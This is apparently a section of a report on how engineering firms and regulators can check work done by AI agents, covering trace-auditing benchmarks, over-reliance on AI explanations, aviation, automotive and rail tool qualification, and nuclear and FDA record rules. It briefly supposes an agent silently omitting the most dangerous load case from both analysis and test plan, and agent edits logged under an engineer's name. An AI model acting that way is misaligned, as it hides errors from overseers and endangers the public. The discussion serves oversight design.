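Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much higher scores on the same traces by having GPT-5.4 judge each step separately. They were testing their own company's method, and their score is the share of reported errors that match a label. A program that reported one labelled error and missed ten others would score 100 percent. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instead counts how many of the labelled errors a program finds, so the two papers' scores on these traces are not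 comparable. The labels are also inconsistent. The same malformed tool call is sometimes attributed to the model that wrote it and sometimes to the tool that received it.

Other tests require finding the step where a failed run first went wrong. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple method that reads a run step by step, on short runs with mostly artificial errors. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 real failures, with an average of 156 steps each.

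| Test | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, research questions | GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace at once | 15% |
| TRAIL, research questions | GPT-5.4 judges each step | 62% |
| TRAIL, software repairs | GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace at once | 1% |
| TRAIL, software repairs | GPT-5.4 judges each step | 64% |
| Short runs, about 8 steps | Simple step-by-step reading | 66–72% |
| Long runs, about 156 steps | Best of six methods | 24% |

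Stronger models raised the last figure to only about 30 percent on a sample of 200 runs. People also find the task hard. When two annotators studied the same long run, they chose the same step in 40 percent of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38 percent.

One of these failures resembles a units error in engineering. A travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but not the hotel cost, so the trace contained both a real correction and the original mistake. Zhang and colleagues used only runs that had already failed, whereas an auditor usually doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

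### Do explanations help?

An agent's explanation can draw attention to a weak step or make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

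| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly, because showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. The differences in the last column are small enough that they could be due to chance. Arguments on both sides look promising but need a larger test.

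Other experiments give conflicting results on whether explanations improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they raised accuracy on law-school admission questions from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, though participants still recovered from less than half of the AI's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, which may explain the difference. A reader can check a short logical argument by following its steps. An engineer can similarly check a formula for the shear in a wall, but not a bare assurance that the finite elements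 were small enough.

Professional experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

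That experiment used a simulated product with a high error rate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports weaker over-reliance, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their real jobs. Many studies that found strong over-reliance used online workers with little reason to be careful. Engineers who review their own firm's parts may therefore do better than these figures suggest, if they have time.

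Reviewers' limited time and attention are also a problem. At GKN, the review that the whole arrangement depended on took six minutes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's error when doing so took extra effort. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot checks instead of full reviews, and a small study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on. Pradas Gómez and colleagues warn that agents could take over the mundane work and leave engineers with an "exhausting supervisory role".

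### Responsible charge

Professional rules make a named person answerable for engineering work. In the United States, states license engineers, and a licensed engineer puts a seal on documents such as bridge plans. By doing so, the engineer claims to have prepared the plans or had responsible charge of them. The model law of NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the work. A seal does not guarantee that the design is free of errors.

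The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, holds that an engineer has responsible charge only if they took part in the design decisions, not if they only reviewed documents someone else had prepared. This is a demanding rule for engineers who use agents. GKN's two sessions illustrate this difference, though they took place in Sweden, outside these rules. The engineer who ran every script and looked at each result had closer control than the one who typed "yes" to a seven-step plan, although both ended up with the same files.

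NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea to AI in Case 24-02, about a fictional environmental engineer. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and checked the draft thoroughly. The engineer also used AI-assisted tools to draw up plans for changes at the site, but reviewed those only at a high level. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

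The Board partly accepted the use of AI for the report because the engineer had checked it thoroughly, but objected that the engineer had put the client's confidential information into a public tool. It faulted the engineer for failing to maintain responsible charge of the plans, but did not consider the drawing tools unethical in themselves. It found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

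The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a British-based body with members worldwide, is stricter about disclosure. Its standard on AI, in force since March 2026, requires members to tell clients in writing when they will use AI for a service, and to record whether they judge its output to be reliable. In Canada, British Columbia's engineering regulator requires a documented review of structural designs by an engineer who did not work on them, whether or not anyone used AI. Nuclear rules also call for independent verification of designs.

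### When a signature is evidence

An engineer's signature doesn't make up for everything the trace leaves unproven. It means that a competent person has accepted the design and may lose their licence or be sued if it fails. That risk gives a reviewer a reason to check carefully, but it doesn't provide more time or better sources. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that over-reliance on automation seems to vary with accountability.

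A firm can't tell from a signature whether the reviewer catches half of the serious errors or signs everything, so it has to measure how many its reviewers catch. As with automatic checks, it could plant known errors in some of the designs and remove them before anyone uses the files.

The collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City shows that an engineer's signature does not guarantee that the design was checked. In 1981 two suspended walkways fell and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed replacing each long hanger rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The shop drawings carried the structural engineers' review stamp, but the engineers had not calculated whether the new connection was strong enough. Missouri later revoked the licences of two of them. The stamp helped to establish who was responsible, but it gave the builders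 no evidence that the connection would hold.

### What the reviewer should write down

The reviewer's own record should let someone else see what work the reviewer did independently of the agent. For the load factor at GKN, an invented record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected result, written before opening the agent's files | Fx in load case 37 is 12.5 thousand pounds. With the correction, the input file should have 57.8 kilonewtons; without it, 55.6. |
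| Sources | The load file and the correction notice, both requested directly from the manufacturer |
| Comparison | The agent's file has 57.8. The hash of that file is attached. |
| Agent's choices examined | It renamed port to left and starboard to right. This agrees with the drawing. |
| Doubts and answers | The notice did not say whether 1.04 applied to every load case. The manufacturer's reply is attached. |
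| Not checked | The finite element model |
| Decision | Accepted for this delivery only, with the reviewer's name, the date and the time spent |

The reviewer should record their own decision before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before they see it, and a timestamp on the reviewer's first entry would show that they did. The reviewer should also list any errors found, including those the agent has since fixed, because a long series of reviews with no findings may mean that reviewers are not looking for errors.

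A language model could fill in this form as easily as any other, so a colleague should repeat some of the calculations and confirm that the manufacturer sent the reply.

Checking a few of the 100 load cases by hand can catch an error that affects all of them, such as a missing factor, but will probably miss one that affects only a few. Software should check all 100, and the engineer can then use a hand calculation to test whether the software uses the right formula.

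## How do aviation, automotive and rail certifiers treat evidence produced with a tool?

An engineer who has software check all 100 load cases trusts that software instead of looking at each number. Long before AI agents existed, certifiers had to decide when to allow this, because engineers already relied on compilers, code generators and test programs. For software in aircraft, cars and trains, their rules depend mainly on what an error in the tool's output could do and whether anyone would notice it. For aircraft structures, certifiers look instead at how well the analysis method has predicted the results of physical tests.

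### Traceability in aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the 2011 standard DO-178C as a way to show that civil aircraft software is fit for use. The American standards body RTCA wrote it with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Developers first assign the software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to D (minor), with E for no effect on safety. Higher levels require developers to meet more objectives, with more independent checking.

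Developers must show traceability. Suppose an engine's control software has to shut off the fuel if a shaft spins faster than 105 percent of its normal speed. The developer links this requirement to more detailed ones, such as how to combine the readings of three speed sensors, and links each detailed requirement to the code that implements it, its tests and their results. The links work in both directions, so a reviewer can also start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves.

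The gaps are the most useful part:

| Gap in the links | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| A requirement has no code | A missing function |
| A requirement has no test | A function that nobody has shown to work |
| Code has no requirement | An unintended function, such as a test mode that someone forgot to remove |
| A detailed requirement has no parent | Something the designers added, which the safety engineers have to assess |

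Developers of level A to C software also measure which parts of the code ran while they tested the requirements. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

A link is only someone's claim that a piece of code implements a requirement, and even a wrong link makes the requirement look covered. An AI agent could produce thousands of plausible links in an afternoon. To check them, a reviewer would have to open a sample and read the linked code.

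Even correct links do not record why the developers preferred one design. With three speed sensors, the software could use the average reading or the middle one. If the shaft turns at 100 percent and a broken sensor reports 160, the average is 120 and the software shuts down a healthy engine, while the middle reading is still 100. The links would be equally complete for both designs. DO-178C requires some reasons elsewhere, for example in the design description, which has to explain decisions that trace to safety-related system requirements. But these explanations cover only part of the design, and a complete set of links does not show that the explanations are good.

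Pradas Gómez and colleagues require a different kind of traceability from an agent, which links each file to the step that produced it. A firm could have both kinds of link for the same piece of code, showing what the code is for and where it came from, and still have no record of why the agent took the average.

### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C requires developers to carry out certain activities, such as reviewing code against its requirements. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these activities and nobody verifies the tool's output, the developer must qualify the tool, following the companion document DO-330. The certifier then counts the tool's output towards compliance, which is called "certification credit". The credit applies only to one specific aircraft system, so a firm cannot qualify a tool once and use it everywhere.

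The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informal paper from a user group of the two standards bodies, explains when a developer can skip tool qualification. A tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to show compliance, or if somebody independently verifies its output. For a tool that only looks for errors, that verification has to cover the activity the tool replaced, because reviewing the tool's report would not reveal the errors it missed.

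Independent verification can remove the need to qualify a tool, even one that can introduce errors into the final software. Compilers can introduce such errors because they turn source code into the program that flies, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists them among the tools that threaten the software's integrity. But according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, typical projects do not qualify their compiler, because testing the finished software also tests what the compiler did.

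If nobody verifies the output, the developer has to decide which of three criteria applies. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells test tools, sets them out:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its output to justify cutting other verification or development work.
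3. The tool could miss an error, but the developer uses it only in place of the check it performs.

A program that checks source code against a coding standard normally falls under criterion 3. If the developer also argued that a clean result made some later tests unnecessary, criterion 2 would apply. This matters because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the developer is asking to remove one on the grounds that an earlier one is good enough (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*).

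The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: replaces other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: replaces only its own check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14. Most tools are TQL-5, for which the developer needs no evidence of how the tool was built. The developer writes down what the tool must do for the project, installs it where people will use it, and shows that it does those things there. TQL-4 is more demanding because someone must also describe every function of the tool and part of its internal architecture, and verify that the tool matches the description. If the supplier cannot provide this,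 Pothon notes, the developer can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but loses the extra credit and must do the checks it would have replaced.

Qualification also commits a firm to one version of a tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research program that uses mathematical proof to search software for errors, calls tool qualification the most significant of its compliance problems. A project would need a record of the tool's known faults and a system to ensure that developers use only the qualified version. Each release that changes what the tool can do may require a new qualification.

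### Cars and trains

ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, grades tools on two questions. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the development process would prevent or catch the tool's mistakes, TD2 if the confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the tool confidence level, TCL:

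| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: no possible effect | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: possible effect | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A firm needs the most evidence about a tool rated TCL3 and none about one rated TCL1, so the name "tool confidence level" is a little misleading. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the supplier developed the tool, tests of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool used on the most hazardous functions, it favours the last two. A record of use counts only for the version that was used, so that method is a poor fit for language models that vendors replace every few months.

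The rail standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools support testing or verification and could miss a fault but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that ends up in the program or its data. Firms must justify their choice of T2 and T3 tools and explain what could go wrong and how they would handle it. For a T3 tool, they also need evidence that the output is correct or that they would detect a failure.

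### One agent in two jobs

Suppose a firm develops level A software for an engine controller and gives one agent two jobs. In the first, the agent writes a script that calculates a table of fuel-valve limits from test data. The table goes into the controller, and engineers recalculate every value by a separate method. In the second, the agent compares source code with the detailed requirements and returns a pass or fail, and the firm cancels the review that engineers used to do.

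The table also classifies the two jobs as if the firm were working on a comparable controller for a car or a train.

| | Writes a script, and engineers check every value | Its verdict replaces the code review |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | A wrong limit gets into the controller | A fault stays in the code |
| DO-178C | Criterion 1, but no qualification because of the check | Criterion 3 and TQL-5, or criterion 2 and TQL-4 if the firm also drops some tests |
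| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1 | TI2 and probably TD3, so TCL3 |
| EN 50716 | T3, with the check as evidence that the output is correct | T2, with a justification that covers missed faults |

The agent could use the same model and instructions in both jobs and leave equally clean traces. Its classification differs because in the second job people have stopped doing something they still do in the first. A firm therefore has to classify each use of the agent rather than the agent in general, and classify it again whenever an engineer stops checking something.

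The first job can easily become a harder case if the firm keeps the script and runs it unchanged next year on new test data without recalculating the values. The script then becomes an unverified tool whose output goes straight into level A software, which makes it TQL-1, with 76 objectives instead of none.

If the engineers recalculate with a program and accept its result without checking it, that program itself needs qualification, probably at TQL-5. This may still be the best arrangement, because a small program that recalculates a table is far easier to specify and test than an agent. DO-330 has an entry on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. Firms could leave the agent unqualified and spend their qualification budget on the checking program.

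Qualifying the agent for the second job would be hard, even though TQL-5 has only 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box, so nobody would have to explain how the language model works. The firm would still have to state what the tool does and show that it does it. For a coding-standard checker, the statement might be that the tool reports every use of a banned command, which a modest set of tests can support. For the agent, it would be something like "reports every place where the code departs from its requirements", and code can do that in more ways than anybody could test. Planting faults in the code would give an estimate of how many the agent misses, but wouldn't show that the tool meets its specification.

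An agent may also pass a piece of code on one run and fail it on the next. DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. A firm that uses a vendor's hosted model may not control which version it is qualifying.

A firm can avoid the expense of qualifying the agent by claiming no credit for its work. The agent looks for faults, but engineers still carry out the full review, and the firm does not use the agent's results to show compliance. This works only if the engineers actually review the code, preferably before they see those results.

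GKN's set-up is similar, so for tool qualification it relies entirely on the engineer's check. That check took six minutes, and under DO-178C a certifier would want to know whether it covered everything the script did.

### Aircraft structures

GKN's stress analysis is not airborne software, so DO-178C does not apply to it. Engines have their own certification rules, but the US rule for the structure of large passenger aircraft, 14 CFR 25.307, shows how certifiers treat a strength calculation. The June 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires manufacturers to show compliance for each critical loading condition. They may use analysis only if the structure is of a kind "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise they must test.

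In the tests, the structure must carry limit loads, the highest the aircraft is expected to meet in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate loads, normally 1.5 times the limit loads, for at least three seconds without failing.

The section was last amended in 2014. In the same year, the Federal Aviation Administration issued guidance on it, and the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) states that the basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s. The guidance accepts standard engineering formulas as reliable where the path of the load through the structure is clear and the engineer understands the formula's limits. For complex modern structures, finite element models count as reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. How much new testing a manufacturer needs depends on how closely the structure resembles one that somebody has already tested:

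| Structure | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| New: significantly different concepts, geometry or materials | Analysis, with new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new: comparable to a tested design | Analysis that earlier tests validated, with limited further tests |
| Derivative: nearly identical to a tested design | Analysis supported by the earlier tests |

A heavier version of an aircraft with somewhat thicker panels and larger fasteners may need no new tests, but a change in rib spacing may need some if it forces extensive changes to the validated model. The manufacturer has to justify the category by comparing features such as geometry, materials and internal loads. The Sleipner team would have found this hard, because the earlier platform it relied on used similar elements in a different part of the structure. The FAA also expects manufacturers to investigate whenever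 a test disagrees with the analysis, even if the part survived.

In tool qualification, a software certifier checks whether the tool does what its user says it does, whereas a structures certifier uses physical tests to check whether the method has predicted the behaviour of this kind of structure. So a finite element program can be free of faults and still be unproven for a new composite wing.

Under rules like these, a more inventive AI agent creates more testing work. If an agent searches thousands of shapes and finds a bracket unlike anything in service, the design probably counts as "new" and needs strength tests, however many simulations it has passed. If the agent only feeds new loads into a validated model, as at GKN, the existing tests may be enough.

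A physical test can miss an error in the loads themselves. Suppose someone forgets a correction like the 1.04 factor, so the stated loads on an aircraft part are too low. The stress analysis and the physical test will both use the low figures. The part may pass at 1.5 times the stated load, which is only 1.5 / 1.04 ≈ 1.44 times the true load. The test would still validate the model, since their results agree, even though the error had reduced the safety margin.

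### What certifiers are writing about AI

Most of the new work on AI in aviation concerns systems that run in the aircraft or help to operate it. These systems are hard to certify under the older rules because they are trained rather than written. A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, but no particular number among the millions in a neural network corresponds to "recognise a runway". *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responding by adding to the usual development process a parallel branch for preparing data, training the model and validating it. The evidence shifts from links between requirements and code to records of the data and measurements of how well the model performs on new cases.

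EASA has published its thinking in a series of concept papers. The most recent final issue, EASA (2024), covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA (2026), a proposed third issue, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Consultation on it closed on 12 August 2026.

EASA is also turning some of this into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which the agency drew up in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to each field of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements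 for each field.

The main industry standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning is late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE has worked on it since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when the committee's slides, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The accompanying report on use cases has slipped by about a year, to June 2027.

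The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets no requirements. It is mainly a plan for finding a way to assure AI used in flight. It notes that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which is rarely possible with a trained model. It also advises treating AI as an algorithm or a computer and never as a human, because describing AI as a colleague makes it less clear who is responsible. The FAA wrote this with pilots in mind, but it applies equally well to an engineering record in which the "reviewer" of a design is an AI agent.

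ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI inside road vehicles. It also covers confidence in the software tools that developers use to build that AI. If a language model reviews ordinary brake software, the firm has to use the tool grid in ISO 26262 instead.

### AI that designs the product

A finished product may contain no part of the AI system used to design it. The FAA mentions ACAS X, the latest standard for systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. Its developers used machine learning to produce weighted models of risk, instead of rules that people had worked out scenario by scenario. Aircraft carry the resulting tables of numbers but not the program that generated them, so certifiers can test the tables as they would any others. Similarly, code that flies at level A has to meet the level A objectives whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

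Rules that rely on examining the product work well for faults that an examination can find. They work less well when the agent did the examining or chose which cases to run, and very little has been written specifically about AI doing those tasks.

| Document | AI inside the product | AI used to design the product |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-330 | A poor fit for trained models | General tool rules from 2011 |
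| ISO 26262 | A poor fit for trained models | General tool rules |
| EASA concept papers, ED-324/ARP6983 | Main subject | Not the focus |
| FAA roadmap | Main subject | A separate strand on using AI in development and testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Main subject | Tools that build the vehicle's AI |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Covered | Covered, without requirements |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a cross-industry technical report on AI and functional safety published in January 2024, is the exception because it treats the use of AI to design safety functions separately from AI that performs them and from conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment. It has separate usage levels for AI used only as a development tool. But a technical report sets no requirements, so a certifier cannot hold anyone to it. In 2025 the responsible committee was still drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to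 include requirements.

Researchers have begun to suggest criteria that rules for design agents might use. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how easily people can observe what it produces. Impact and observability closely resemble the two questions in ISO 26262's grid. Autonomy is new and probably needed. A compiler never decides to skip a file or try a different approach after an error, so there was little need for the older standards to cover autonomy.

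The largest gap is in structural analysis. A firm that lets an agent review flight code has to qualify the agent or keep the human review. The FAA's guidance on structures has no comparable step for a tool that prepares the loads, builds the model or picks the critical cases. The FAA assumes that engineers do this work competently and relies on tests to expose a bad method. An agent that leaves the most dangerous load case out of the analysis could also leave it out of the test plan.

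## What records do nuclear, medical-device and building regulators and the EU AI Act require?

The FAA assumes in its guidance on aircraft structures that competent engineers prepare the loads and pick the critical cases. US nuclear regulations also require someone else to check such engineering work. Regulators of medicines, medical devices and tall buildings have detailed rules on records too, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for some AI systems. Some of these rules require a record of events, such as who changed a file and when, and others require reasons, such as why a calculation method suits the problem. An agent's trace can supply many of the events but few of the reasons.

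### A second person for nuclear designs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which contains 18 quality criteria for the parts of a nuclear plant that prevent accidents or limit their effects. Criterion III, quoted in an NRC paper on engineering inspections, requires a plant to carry its regulatory requirements and design basis correctly into specifications, drawings and procedures.

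Someone other than the original designers must verify the design, for example through a design review, a different or simpler calculation, or tests. The checkers may work for the same organisation as the designers. The rule for storing spent fuel, reproduced by FindLaw, is nearly identical. *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, as reproduced by Chan Robles, requires later changes, including those made on site, to have controls comparable to those on the original design.

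Criterion XVII mostly requires records of events. A plant must keep the results of reviews, inspections, tests and audits, along with the qualifications of the people involved. An inspection record must identify the inspector, the result, whether it was acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiency.

The requirement for reasons is clearer in NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that nuclear firms commonly use to comply with Appendix B. A design analysis must state its purpose, method, assumptions, inputs and references in enough detail for a qualified person to check the result without asking the author. For a computer calculation, the file must also identify the program and version, and include the inputs, outputs, evidence that the program works, and the basis for applying it to the physical problem. That basis is close to Toulmin's warrant, which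 an agent's trace normally leaves out. A written basis can still be wrong, like the Sleipner team's reasons for accepting the skewed elements.

### Design software and agents under NQA-1

Under NQA-1, firms can verify a design program in advance or verify its results each time they use it. Advance verification must show that the program solves its equations correctly within stated limits and that the equations suit the physical problem.

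Suppose a firm has verified a pipe-stress program for temperatures up to 350 °C, and an AI agent runs it at 400 °C. The solver converges and the trace shows a pass, but somebody has to check the result separately because the run is outside the verified range. A reviewer could notice the problem only if the record contained the temperature, the program version and the verified limits.

An agent would be much harder to verify in advance than the pipe-stress program, since nobody can list the limits of a plain-language request. A firm would probably have to verify the agent's results every time, as it would in aviation to avoid qualifying the tool. Nuclear firms can also accept a commercial design program through dedication, in which they identify the characteristics that matter for safety and confirm that the program has them. A hosted language model that changes without notice is poorly suited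 to this process.

It is less clear who counts as the designer when an AI agent does most of the design work. If the agent is the designer, the engineer who reads its output could be the independent checker. But under NQA-1, even supervisors generally cannot verify a subordinate's design if they dictated the approach, ruled out alternatives or set the design inputs, unless nobody else is competent to verify it. A cursory review by a supervisor does not count as verification.

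The GKN engineer who handed over the task file and typed "yes" to the plan had already accepted the agent's inputs and approach. Under nuclear rules, that engineer would probably count as one of the designers, so a second engineer would have to verify the work. Appendix B dates from 1970 and does not address this situation.

Its wording may also be changing. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026, so a firm should check the current text.

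### What nuclear regulators have written about AI

The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 sorts uses of AI by autonomy. At the lower levels, AI gives insights to or works with people, who make the decisions. At the higher levels, AI makes the decisions, first under human supervision and then without it. An agent that prepares every input and picks the cases to simulate might rank low on this scale because an engineer signs the result. The scale doesn't measure how much of the agent's work that engineer examined.

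In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper recommends starting from existing nuclear standards and adjusting the controls to how autonomous the AI is and the consequences if it fails. It sets no requirements, and none of its principles replaces the separate check in Appendix B.

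### Who changed a medical record

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997, covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires firms to keep or submit. Firms must validate the systems that hold these records and keep secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of each entry, change or deletion. Changes must not hide earlier information. Firms must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and FDA inspectors can examine and copy the trail.

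If a technician changes the load in a fatigue test from 2.3 to 3.2 kilonewtons, a Part 11 audit trail should show an inspector both values, who made the change and when. Part 11 does not require the technician to give a reason, so a firm with a complete audit trail could still be unable to tell whether the technician corrected a typing mistake or raised the load to match a new requirement. A separate FDA rule for laboratory studies of safety, 21 CFR Part 58, does require a reason for any change to an automated data entry.

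An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Stating the meaning would help with work done by AI agents, because an engineer who approves a file has not necessarily reviewed it.

An agent that works under an engineer's login would undermine the audit trail, because its changes would appear under the engineer's name. Giving the agent a separate account easily solves this problem.

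In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing this rule's audit-trail clause but would continue to enforce the record-keeping duties in its other rules.

### More evidence for riskier simulations

ASME's standard V&V 40, published in 2018, covers how to judge whether a simulation should influence a decision about a medical device, which an audit trail doesn't show. The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer. It then rates the model's risk by how much the simulation influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

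Suppose a manufacturer adds a new size to a range of metal hip stems, and an agent builds a finite element model of each size. The manufacturer could use the models in three ways.

| Use of the simulation | Influence | Consequence of an error | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of five early sketches to develop | High, because nobody tests the sketches | Low: wasted design time | Checks of the inputs and the element size |
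| Pick the weakest size for a fatigue test | Medium, because a physical test follows | High: a weak stem could break in a patient | The same checks, measurements on existing stems and a colleague's review |
| Replace the fatigue test for the new size | High, because little else supports the decision | High: a weak stem could break in a patient | Closer agreement with measurements across the range, and an outside reviewer who repeats the main runs |

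Suppose the model predicts a peak stress of 340 megapascals in the new size, and the metal can withstand 400 under repeated loading. Measurements on existing stems differ from the model by up to 20 percent. The true stress could then be 340 × 1.2 = 408 megapascals, so the manufacturer has no good case for skipping the test. If the measurements agreed within 5 percent, the stress could reach only 357, and the case would be much better, provided the new size resembled the ones measured. The less accurate model would still be good enough to choose between early sketches with predicted stresses of 340 and 600.

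The "medium" rating in the middle row may be too low, because a physical test reduces the simulation's influence only if the simulation was not used to choose what to test. If the model identifies the wrong size as the weakest, the manufacturer tests a stronger stem, gets a pass and never learns that the weaker one would have failed.

V&V 40 lists 13 factors for judging a model, from the quality of the software to how well the validation tests match the intended use. One factor, use error, covers mistakes by the person who sets up and runs the model. An AI agent's wrong units or missing load factor would count as use error. The standard's example scale for this factor runs from no check to an outside reviewer who reproduces important simulations. The manufacturer chooses a level and justifies it, and the FDA can challenge the choice.

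In November 2023, the FDA adopted much of this approach in its final guidance on simulation in device submissions. The guidance applies to models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not to stand-alone machine-learning models. It would therefore cover the finite element model of the hip stem, but it would cover the agent that built the model only indirectly, as a possible source of use error.

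### The FDA's draft on AI evidence for drugs

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) extends the same idea to AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the sponsor assesses whether a model's output is credible for one context of use, in proportion to the model's risk. The sponsor follows seven steps, from defining the question to deciding whether the model is adequate, which include writing a plan and reporting any departures from it.

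Two of the FDA's examples show how other evidence lowers the risk. In one, an AI model's output alone determines which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could also be serious, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before release, so the risk is only medium.

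The draft does not cover AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for internal efficiency, such as drafting a submission, if that use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of results. An agent that writes up a study is therefore outside its scope, unless it also selects or alters the results.

The guidance was still a non-binding draft on 18 October 2026, when the software vendor IntuitionLabs updated its page *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, also non-binding, which include documentation and a clear context of use.

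### The golden thread for tall buildings

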